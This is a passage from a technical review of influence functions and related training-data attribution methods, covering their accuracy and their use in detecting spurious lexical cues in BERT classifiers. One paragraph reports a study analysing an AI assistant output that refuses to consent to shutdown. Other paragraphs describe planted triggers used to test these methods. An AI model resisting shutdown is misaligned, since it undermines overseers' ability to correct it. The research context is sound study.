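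This is easiest to see for TracIn on the last layer at a single checkpoint. Let $\delta_i$ be the vector of label probabilities for text $i$ minus a vector with a 1 for its label and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives a toxic tweet a probability of 0.6 for "toxic", then $\delta_i = (-0.4, 0.4)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is the product $\delta_i f_i^\top$, and the dot product of two such gradients is

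$$g_t \cdot g_i = (\delta_t \cdot \delta_i)\,(f_t \cdot f_i)$$

Suppose the model labels a test tweet toxic with a confidence of 0.88, so $\delta_t = (-0.12, 0.12)$, and three training tweets are equally similar to it by the model's measure.

| Training label | Probability of "toxic" | $\delta_i$ | $\delta_t \cdot \delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.60 | (−0.40, 0.40) | 0.096 |
| Toxic | 0.99 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.0024 |
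| Non-toxic | 0.60 | (0.60, −0.60) | −0.144 |

The poorly fitted toxic tweet supports the prediction 40 times as strongly as the well-fitted one. The non-toxic tweet, which the model misclassifies, opposes it more strongly than either toxic tweet supports it. This is why mislabelled examples dominate the rankings, and why a typical example of a cue can get a low score if the model already uses the cue to classify it.

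The methods differ in which parts they keep.

| Method | Fit of the training text | Fit of the test text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Yes | Yes | Weighted by the inverse Hessian |
| TracIn | Yes | Yes | Unweighted, summed over checkpoints |
| Representer points | Yes | No | Dot product of last-layer vectors |
| RelatIF (second version, two labels, last layer) | Only whether it supports or opposes | Yes | A cosine weighted by the inverse Hessian |
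| Plain similarity | No | No | Dot product, cosine or distance |

The fit of the test text is the same for every training example, so with two labels its size doesn't affect the ranking.

The inverse Hessian, which weights the similarity, can reverse a score's sign. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on the raw pixel values of handwritten digits, which are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training image with the test image's label counts as helpful and every other image as harmful. When they included it, many images with the same label were harmful. In another of their experiments, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

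The similarity part of the score is the useful one for finding cues, because it reflects how the model represents the texts. Two tweets about unrelated subjects can have similar vectors because both contain "!". A training tweet that seems irrelevant to a human reader may then rank high among the supporting examples, which is a reason to suspect a cue. The score is a single number for the whole training text, so it does not identify the shared feature.

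### Costs and the choice of the last layer

The time per test text depends mostly on how many parameters the method covers. Han and colleagues scored 10,000 training examples for each test text on a newer graphics card than Pezeshkpour and colleagues used, so the first row below is not directly comparable with the others.

| Method | Part of BERT | Time per test text |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function (Han and colleagues) | Top four layers and output layer | About 10 minutes |
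| Influence function (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | Top five layers | About 5 minutes |
| Influence function (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | Output layer only | Under 0.01 seconds |
| Similarity (Pezeshkpour and colleagues) | Last-layer vector | Under 0.0001 seconds |

Computing influence scores for the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 would take about six days at five minutes each. TracIn avoids the Hessian but needs gradients for every training example at every checkpoint. Developers can compute these gradients once and store compressed versions, although *LoRIF* (2026) still describes storing or recomputing gradients as a bottleneck for repeated queries of large datasets.

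In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) do most of the computation in advance. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 10,000 different subsets of training data and recorded its loss on other texts. They then trained an encoder to produce vectors whose similarity reflects those results. The encoder processes texts about 80 times as fast as the gradient method they compare it with, and stores 384 numbers per text instead of 18,432.

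Many implementations reduce computation by using only the last layer. With two labels, BERT's output layer has 1,536 weights, so its Hessian has about 2.4 million entries and an ordinary computer can invert it directly. The gradients $\delta_i f_i^\top$ can be computed without a backward pass through the network. Another advantage is that training the last layer on fixed vectors is logistic regression, whose loss does not curve downward in any direction. By contrast, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that LiSSA became less stable as they added layers.

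Despite the saving, last-layer scores can miss relevant influence when the suspected cue is a token. They treat everything below the output layer as fixed, so they don't measure how a training tweet helped tie "##oft" to the toxic label in those lower layers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that scores from the top five layers and from the output layer alone ranked training examples similarly, but neither set of scores covered the lower seven layers or the embeddings. Yeh and colleagues' 2022 method applies TracIn to the embedding table instead.

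## How accurate influence scores are

An influence score predicts how deleting a training example would change a model's behavior, so the natural test is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the prediction. The predictions match well for simple models but often don't for neural networks, and researchers disagree about whether the scores or the test is at fault.

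### The assumptions that fine-tuning breaks

The derivation assumes a convex loss, one that curves upward in every direction, so that training reaches the same minimum from any starting point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has such a loss, but a fine-tuned BERT does not.

Because BERT's loss is not convex, many different sets of parameters fit the training data about equally well. The random seed sets the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples, so it helps determine which set training reaches. The resulting models can differ greatly. When Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT 20 times on the same data, five runs failed altogether. If a developer deletes a tweet and retrains with a new seed, the new seed may affect the prediction more than the deletion does.

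Fine-tuning also stops before the loss reaches a minimum. A developer could avoid the problem of seeds by removing the tweet and continuing from the trained parameters, but the parameters would then change partly because of the extra training. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured this effect in an image classifier trained on 1.2 million images. Two more passes over the full training set, with nothing deleted, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679.

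### Removing groups of examples

A spurious cue usually occurs in many training texts, so a developer often needs to know the effect of removing all of them. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether adding up the influence scores of the examples in a group predicts the effect of removing the group. They used logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions behind influence scores. On each of five datasets, including spam filtering and digit recognition, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. They formed the groups in seven ways, one of which was to take examples with similar values on a single feature. This resembles collecting texts that share a cue.

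The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. This measure compares two rankings, and is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate, and were usually too small.

The cause is the loss of curvature that made the prediction for a single "##oft" tweet too small. For $m$ identical examples, the relation is roughly

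$$\text{actual effect} \approx \frac{\text{predicted effect}}{1 - mc}$$

where $c$ is the share of the curvature in that direction that one copy supplies. If five identical tweets supply all of it, $c$ is 0.2. The prediction for deleting one tweet is then 80% of the true effect, but it is only 40% for deleting three and 20% for deleting four. The underestimate is therefore worst when a group contains most of the evidence about a feature, as the texts containing a rare cue do.

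Two groups with the same predicted effect can also have very different actual effects. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the predicted and estimated effects had opposite signs. The high correlations they found on real datasets are therefore not mathematically guaranteed to hold on other data.

They also grouped MNLI's training examples by the crowd worker who wrote them. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on some genres made it worse on others. The classifier was a logistic regression on a bag-of-words representation and got only 50.4% of the test set right, so these results may not carry over to BERT.

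### Fragility in deeper networks

Basu and colleagues examined networks that break the assumptions. They began with the Iris dataset of flower measurements, on which the networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers reduced it too.

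Influence scores were less accurate for larger image classifiers. For the handwritten digit with the highest test loss, the correlation fell from 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million images, it was below 0.15 for both test images.

The scores were more accurate for the highest-ranked training examples, which matter most for finding cues. In the small digit classifier trained with weight decay, the scores of the 100 highest-ranked training images agreed well with retraining, while those of 100 images further down the ranking agreed much less. But even for the top images, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. None of these experiments used text, but given this variation, a developer who verifies the scores for one misclassified tweet cannot assume that the scores for the next are as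 accurate.

### Variation between training runs

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) tests whether influence scores stay the same when a model is retrained. K and Søgaard trained small classifiers on 1,000 images of the digits 0 and 1, changing the starting weights and the order of the data between runs. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the scores from two single runs, and between two sets of scores that were each averaged over 20 runs.

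| Method | Two single runs | Two averages of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.050 | 0.130 |
| Influence function | 0.035 | −0.004 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.604 | 0.749 |
| TracIn | 0.746 | 0.936 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.896 | 0.991 |
| Representer points | 0.935 | 0.995 |

The first row matters most because researchers judge the other methods against leave-one-out retraining. If two retraining experiments disagree this much, no score could agree well with both. The task probably exaggerates this disagreement. The classifiers were right at least 95% of the time, so deleting one of 1,000 images would rarely have a measurable effect, and the measured differences would be mostly noise.

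The results in the influence function's row may also be unusually bad. K and Søgaard inverted the ordinary Hessian and found that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, might have given more stable results.

A stable score can still be wrong. In a second experiment, K and Søgaard added a small mark to 100 training images of one character and labeled them as another, making the mark a planted cue. They then checked whether the marked training images had the most influence on the predictions for marked test images. With scores averaged over 20 models, every method passed on images of digits. On images of the letters A and B, only TracIn and the cosine of gradients passed. Representer points failed on the letters, although they had been among the most stable methods.

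### The question that influence functions answer

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue that much of this criticism uses the wrong test. They divide the difference between an influence estimate and the result of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

| Part | Source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts afresh, while the influence function starts from the trained parameters |
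| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining also continues the unfinished training |
| Linearisation error | The influence function replaces a curve with a straight line |
| Solver error | LiSSA only approximates the product with the inverse matrix |

Only the last two are errors in the usual sense. The first three arise because the influence function describes a different change to the model. Bae and colleagues call the result of that change the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, the PBRF for deleting example $i$ is

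$$\arg\min_\theta \left\{ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{n}\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2 \right\}$$

The term $D_j$ is zero when the prediction for training example $j$ stays the same, and grows as the prediction moves away from its original value. The second term favors a higher loss on the deleted example, and the third is the damping term. The PBRF is therefore the model obtained by partly unlearning one example while keeping the other predictions and all the parameters close to their original values. Unlike retraining, it does not require the original training to have reached a minimum.

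To compare the two standards, Bae and colleagues trained models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model and deleted 20 random training examples one at a time. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in the neural networks. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained parameters | PBRF |
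|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could easily be chance, so the differences between networks are unreliable. But the first and last columns clearly differ. Basu and colleagues found better agreement with retraining partly because they examined the highest-ranked training images, whereas random ones usually have effects close to zero.

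Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This does not show that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Someone looking for cues wants to know whether the classifier would still react to "!" if the toxic tweets containing it had never been in the data. The PBRF for one such tweet holds the predictions for all the others in place, so most of the association between "!" and toxicity remains. Adding up the scores of the whole group does not solve this, because in a digit classifier the linearisation error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

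### Scaling to large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used EK-FAC to compute scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to an image model with 300 million. The researchers checked the scores against the PBRF, rather than by retraining, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and took far less time when there were several predictions to explain. Both agreed with the PBRF better than the plain dot product of gradients did.

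For each model output, the study searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text. Influence was concentrated, but not in just a handful of passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output.

The content of the most influential passages changed with model size. For an output in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, the 810-million-parameter model's top 20 passages shared short strings of tokens with the output, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little connection to its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a story in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Similarly, for a school mathematics problem about selling clips, the smaller model's most influential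 passages included a legal text about clips on an elevator and five passages that merely repeated tokens such as "add", while the larger model's top two passages contained other worked calculations.

The pattern did not hold for a simple factual sentence about measuring inflation, where the top passages for both models contained the key words and the answer. The comparison also relies on people reading the passages for a limited set of outputs. But a separate test with translations supports it. Grosse and colleagues took the English passages that most influenced two English outputs and computed their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those outputs, which share almost no words with the passages. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

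### What the change with scale implies for lexical cues

BERT is smaller than the smallest of these models. If the same trend holds for it, its most influential training texts will often share words with the input even when no spurious cue is involved. Shared wording is therefore weak evidence of a spurious cue in BERT. It would be stronger evidence in a large model, where the most influential texts more often match the input in meaning.

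Large models can still learn spurious cues despite this trend. Grosse and colleagues studied pretraining, in which a token rarely predicts everything that follows. Fine-tuning data, however, can contain a token that predicts the label almost perfectly. In the experiments with planted dates, a model with 24 billion parameters learned to use the dates.

Two of their procedures would also need changing in a search for cues. One is the use of TF-IDF to select candidate passages before scoring them, which they sometimes did to save computation. TF-IDF favours passages with shared words, so finding shared words among the top passages would prove little.

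Grosse and colleagues also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They marked a passage as spurious if the ratio $\lVert a \rVert_2 / \lVert a \rVert_1$ exceeded two thirds, where $a$ lists the influence of each token in the passage. If $m$ tokens share the influence equally, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The filter therefore removes passages in which one or two tokens carry nearly all the influence. A lexical cue would produce the same pattern, and they say they do not know whether such passages reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

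### Negative results on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the common estimators mostly fail. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and checked whether each method ranked a training example of the right kind first. In one task, the right kind was another harmful request, and in others it was a text from the same category or one with the same planted trigger. The table gives the success rate in percent for Llama 2. DataInf is a faster approximation of the influence function, and the method in the last column uses only the similarity of the model's internal representations.

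| Task | Dot product of gradients | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful requests, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions (5 categories) | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Arithmetic (10 categories) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One planted trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five planted triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

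The results with triggers are the most relevant to lexical cues, and they are discouraging. Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence, since a change in parameters does not necessarily change a model's behaviour.

The 0.3% rate in the second row suggests a further reason. Random choice would find a harmful request 8% of the time, so noise alone cannot explain the result. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have topped nearly every list, as outliers did in the image experiments behind RelatIF. Many newer methods divide by the size of the training gradient, but the formula that Li and colleagues give does not. In one case, the dot product and LiSSA both ranked an explanation of linear regression as the most influential example for a response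 about insider trading.

Their test also favours methods that measure similarity. It counts an example as influential if it belongs to the right category, without checking whether removing it changes the output. A method that only recognises harmful requests would score close to 100%, even if some of those requests had no effect on the model.

### Newer estimators and tests by retraining

Tests that do measure retraining rank the methods differently. A common one is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes as testing whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For each subset, one adds up the scores of its examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the models' actual outputs, here multiplied by 100.

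Sun and colleagues used it to evaluate AirRep, an encoder they trained on the measured effects of about 10,000 fine-tuning runs. The table gives averages over four collections of instructions and responses for a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters. LoGra is an influence function that compresses each gradient, corrects it for curvature and scales it to unit length.

| Method | Average LDS |
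|---|---|
| AirRep | 26.2 |
| LoGra | 18.5 |
| LESS | 16.2 |
| TracIn | 11.3 |
| TF-IDF | 10.0 |
| General text embeddings | 7.7 |
| Similarity of last-layer vectors | 3.9 |

Similarity of internal representations, which was almost perfect in Li and colleagues' test, comes last here. The models and data differ, so this doesn't directly refute their result, but it suggests that a method can be good at finding texts of the same kind without being good at predicting the effect of training on them. The best result corresponds to a correlation of only 0.26. AirRep leads partly because it was trained to rank groups of examples by their effects, though the evaluation data were new to it. It also gives the most relevant examples in a group more weight, whereas most methods simply add up the scores.

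In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made sure they knew the true source of a behaviour. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern from a training corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained one GPT-2-type model with those sentences and one without. They then kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these cases, a good influence method should rank the removed sentences highly.

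The success rate depended strongly on the pattern. For phrases like "there are few cars", at best 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target pattern, compared with 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts about the world, the best figures were 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. K-FAC, the simpler predecessor of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and the dot product of compressed gradients was the weakest. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns.

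Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Others reflected a side effect of scaling gradients to equal length. The scaling keeps outliers from dominating, but it also gives more weight to single words in very short texts, so it can favour fragments that only mention the right word. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top results had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

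Sindlinger and colleagues mostly ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one. The subtraction cancels much of what the two test sentences have in common. For reflexives and for words like "anymore", which need a negation, scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on "!" could likewise compare the scores for a tweet with those for a copy without the exclamation mark. The study used one training run per corpus size, so it does not show how much the rankings would vary with the random seed.

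### Which uses need accurate scores

For fine-tuned networks, the evidence does not support uses that depend on the score of each individual example, such as blaming one tweet for a misclassification, predicting how far the model's confidence would fall without it, or paying data owners in proportion to their data's influence. This is because another training run may give different scores, and the scores do not reliably match the effects of retraining. Scores also depend on the method used, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method whose results support the claim they want to make.

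An influence ranking can help find mislabelled examples or possible cues as long as more of them appear near the top than would by chance. Suppose a token occurs in 1% of the training tweets but in three of the ten most supportive ones for a wrong prediction. The token is 30 times as common there as expected, so it is worth testing, even though the other seven tweets may be irrelevant and every score may be off by a factor of two. This is not yet evidence that the classifier relies on the token, because any method that is sensitive to wording will tend to return tweets with "!" for a tweet with "!", whether or not the classifier uses it.

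A deletion test retrains the model without the top-ranked examples. Choosing these examples is less demanding than scoring each one accurately, because the chosen group only has to matter more than a random group of the same size. Han and colleagues ran a check of this kind on BERT. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one for 15 grammatical patterns, removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of sentences at random.

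## Checking influential examples for a suspected cue

Suppose a developer suspects that an NLI classifier predicted entailment because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. The developer can rank the training examples by their influence on that prediction and check whether pairs with high word overlap are unusually common among the most influential. Han and colleagues developed this test in 2020, after checking whether influence scores work on BERT.

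The study fine-tuned two BERT classifiers with the embedding table and lower eight layers frozen. One was trained on 10,000 examples from SST-2 and the other on 10,000 from MNLI, using HANS's two labels. They reached 89.6% accuracy on the SST-2 development set and 84.6% on MNLI's. Scoring each input took about ten minutes, so the study explains predictions for only 50 sentences from SST-2, 50 pairs from MNLI and 30 pairs from HANS, one for each HANS template.

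The inverse Hessian probably had little effect on these scores. Han and colleagues ran LiSSA for 2,500 steps and divided the curvatures by 10,000. With these settings, directions with a curvature well below 4 get nearly the same multiplier, so each score should be close to a plain dot product of gradients. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared attribution methods on the same two datasets, leaving out the Hessian hardly changed the ranking.

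### Deleting the highest-ranked examples

For each test input, Han and colleagues deleted a tenth of the training data, retrained the classifier and measured how much its confidence in the original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Training examples deleted | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting 10% | −6.0 | −11.6 |
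| Most opposing 10% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| 10% with scores nearest zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random 10% | −1.7 | +0.1 |

Deleting the supporting examples had by far the largest effect. Deleting the opposing ones raised confidence only slightly, perhaps because most predictions were already confident.

Part of the drop may have occurred because deleting 1,000 supporting examples, which mostly have the predicted label, also makes that label rarer. If all 1,000 were entailed pairs, the share of entailment in the training data would fall from about 33% to 26%. In a classifier whose odds follow the label proportions, this alone would lower a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.86. Deleting random examples with the same label would have been a better control.

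Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar test, but deleted fewer examples and computed influence scores from the output layer only. Deleting the 500 most influential examples lowered the probability of the predicted label by 53 points on SST-2 and 41 on MNLI, compared with 2 and 3 points for random deletions. It is unclear why these drops are so much larger than those Han and colleagues found after deleting twice as many. Deleting only the 50 most influential examples had little effect on MNLI, lowering the probability by 4.2 points, compared with 3.9 for random ones. Choosing the 50 examples by the distance between their vectors and the input's produced a larger drop of 10 points.

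The deletion tests therefore support using influence scores to identify a large group of training examples that matters for a prediction, but they give much less support for using the scores to rank examples within that group.

### Comparing influence with feature attribution

Feature attribution is a much faster way to explain a prediction. It scores the tokens of the input and needs no training data. Han and colleagues used a version called gradient × input. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $\ell$ is the loss against the predicted label, the token's score is

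$$s_t = -\nabla_{e_t} \ell \cdot e_t$$

This score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the token's embedding were zero. A positive score means the token supports the prediction, and a negative score means the token opposes it.

To see whether the two methods agree, Han and colleagues picked three tokens from each input: the most supporting, the most opposing and the one with the median score. They then looked up training examples that contained each token and had the predicted label. Examples containing the most supporting token had higher influence than the others in sentiment analysis, but lower influence in NLI.

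They also deleted each of these tokens from the input, recomputed the influence scores and counted how many of the most influential training examples stayed the same. If the methods agree, deleting the most supportive token should change the list the most.

| Token deleted | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | NLI, top 10 | NLI, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most supporting | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
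| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most opposing | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

This happened in sentiment analysis, but in NLI the list changed most when Han and colleagues deleted the most opposing token. They conclude that the methods are consistent for sentiment but can give very different explanations for NLI. They suspect that highlighting single words suits tasks where single words indicate the answer, while NLI depends on how words in the two sentences interact.

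The table shows more agreement on NLI than this conclusion suggests. Deleting either extreme token changed the list far more than deleting the median one, so both methods identified the same tokens as important and differed mainly on the direction of their effect. The experiment also cannot show which method was wrong.

Feature attribution has a more basic problem with lexical overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that even a perfect method might highlight every token of a HANS pair, which would not reveal that the overlap mattered.

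### The quadratic test

One of the HANS pairs has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The classifier correctly predicted entailment. These were some of the most influential training pairs:

| Effect on the prediction | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Because you're having fun. | Because you're having fun. | Entailment |
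| Supports | Inverse price caps. | Inward caps on price. | Entailment |
| Supports | Do it now, think 'bout it later. | Don't think about it now, just do it. | Entailment |
| Opposes | H'm, yes, that might be, said John. | Yes, that might be the case, said John. | Non-entailment |

In all of the influential examples, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, but none of the examples is about managers or secretaries, and none turns a passive sentence into an active one. This suggests that the classifier may have reached the right answer through word overlap instead of grammar.

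A handful of striking examples could be a coincidence, so Han and colleagues turned the observation into a measurement over the whole training set:

1. Compute the influence score $I_i$ of every training example for the prediction, in standard deviations from the mean.
2. Measure the suspected cue in every training example. For lexical overlap, call the result $o_i$.
3. Plot the cue against influence and fit a quadratic curve, $o_i \approx a + b I_i + c I_i^2$.
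4. Read the coefficient $c$ of the squared term. If it is clearly positive, the curve rises at both ends, so the cue is more common among strongly supporting and strongly opposing examples than among those with little influence.

The cue should appear at both ends of the ranking because an influence score depends on both similarity and the label. If the classifier represents overlap strongly, its vector for a test pair with high overlap will resemble its vectors for training pairs with high overlap. Such a training pair supports an entailment prediction if its label is entailment and opposes it if its label is non-entailment. Pairs with little overlap are less similar to the test pair, so they rank nearer the middle. There may be few opposing pairs, since MNLI rarely contradicts the overlap rule, but a classifier that follows the rule will fit them badly, which gives them large gradients.

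A straight line would miss a pattern in which overlap is higher at both extremes of influence. Suppose three training pairs have influence scores of −4, 0 and 4, and overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The correlation between influence and overlap is zero, but a quadratic fits perfectly, with a coefficient of $c = 0.4/16 = 0.025$ on squared influence.

Han and colleagues found much smaller coefficients. For HANS pairs that the classifier labelled entailment, $c$ averaged 0.00328. If we ignore the linear term, a training pair five standard deviations from the mean would have an expected overlap about 8 percentage points higher than a pair at the mean. For the 50 natural pairs from MNLI, $c$ averaged 0.00065, which gives a difference of under 2 points at the same distance.

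They also asked whether the classifier had failed to detect the overlap in HANS pairs that it labelled non-entailment. One such pair has the premise "Since the author introduced the actors, the senators called the tourists" and the hypothesis "The senators called the tourists". The average coefficient for the pairs it labelled non-entailment was 0.00330, almost the same as for those it labelled entailment. Han and colleagues infer that the classifier still detected the overlap in the non-entailment pairs.

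This result also shows a weakness of the test. Overlap favours entailment, so when the classifier predicts non-entailment for a pair with complete overlap, something else must have determined the prediction. Yet the coefficient was just as high for such pairs. It seems to measure how strongly the classifier represents a cue, regardless of which label the cue favours or whether it determined the prediction.

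The low coefficient for natural pairs is ambiguous for a similar reason. Han and colleagues take it to mean that the classifier relies less on overlap for those pairs. But HANS pairs have complete overlap and most MNLI pairs do not, so the difference may come from the inputs. Natural MNLI pairs with complete overlap would be a fairer comparison.

### Overlap against negation

Negation is a cue for non-entailment in MNLI, so Han and colleagues tested what happens when it conflicts with overlap. They negated the hypotheses in the HANS pairs whose correct label was entailment. For the premise "The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers", the hypothesis changed from "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". They ran the quadratic test for each cue before and after the change. The table gives the average coefficients in thousandths.

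| Hypothesis | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| Negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

For the original pairs, the negation coefficient was negative, meaning that training pairs with negation were concentrated among those with little influence. After the edit, it became positive, and the overlap coefficient fell by more than 80%. Han and colleagues take this to confirm that the classifier recognises both cues and that the cues compete.

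The negation coefficient rose by 1.40, which is good evidence that the classifier responded to the new word. This change is more informative than the small final value of 0.27, because zero is probably the wrong baseline. A cue that the input lacks can evidently have a coefficient well below zero.

The fall in the overlap coefficient is harder to interpret, because the edit also reduced the overlap. The premise about the lawyers doesn't contain "did", "not" or "see", so the overlap drops from 100% to 57% (four of the seven words in the negated hypothesis). Even without competition, this should make the classifier's vector for the pair less similar to those of high-overlap training pairs. "The lawyers did see the professor" would have been a useful control, since it has an overlap of 67% and no negation. If its coefficient were also low, competition would not be needed to explain the fall.

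### Necessary but not sufficient

Han and colleagues warn that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the classifier exploited it. The evidence that it is not sufficient is stronger than the evidence that it is necessary.

The test is not sufficient, partly because the influential examples may share something else that tends to accompany the cue. Sindlinger and colleagues raise this problem for influence functions in general. Two of the supporting pairs in the table above have premises of only three or four words. If short pairs tend to have high overlap, a classifier that responds to length could produce the same curve. Running the test for length as well would help, and Han and colleagues recommend testing a larger set of possible cues.

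Another possibility is that any measure of similarity would return pairs with high word overlap when the input pair has high word overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues provide a check on this. They took HANS pairs that a BERT classifier had wrongly labelled entailment and measured the average overlap in the ten highest-ranked MNLI training pairs.

| Ranking method | Average overlap in the top ten |
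|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Similarity in a general sentence encoder | 0.39–0.41 |
| Influence function | 0.44 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.44 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.56 |
| RelatIF | 0.56 |
| Distance between the classifier's own vectors | 0.57 |

The general encoder, which had no training on NLI labels in this experiment, did no better than chance. The classifier's own vectors did much better, so overlap is prominent in what this classifier learned, and not every similarity measure picks it up. This does not show that the output layer uses overlap.

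In the same table, plain influence functions, the method Han and colleagues used, barely beat random choice, which casts doubt on the original test. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that unnormalised methods cannot usefully identify overlap. However, they scored only the output layer and looked at ten training pairs per input, while Han and colleagues also scored the top four layers and fitted a curve to all 10,000 pairs. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, since a coefficient of 0.0033 implies only a modest rise in overlap unless the scores are extreme.

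A few extreme scores can largely determine $c$ in a quadratic fit, because a training pair 20 standard deviations from the mean has a squared score of 400. Plain influence functions return the same outliers for many inputs. If those outliers happened to have high overlap, $c$ would be positive for all of those inputs, however the classifier handled them. Using cosine scores or RelatIF would reduce this risk.

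The condition is necessary only if the influence method finds the cue whenever the classifier relies on it. Jain, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* on a related task, labelling each word in a news story as part of a name or not. They planted an artificial token in the training data, and the resulting model clearly relied on it, labelling every word that followed the token as a person. Yet the most influential training example contained the token for only 26.3% of these predictions, whereas scoring single words inside the training examples found the token every time.

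Jain and colleagues computed influence from the final layers without a Hessian, and each example in their task has many separate labels, which may make its overall score less informative. Checking only the top example is also a stricter test than fitting a curve to all of them. Still, a low coefficient or an unremarkable list of influential examples is weak evidence that a classifier ignores a cue.

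### Later versions of the check

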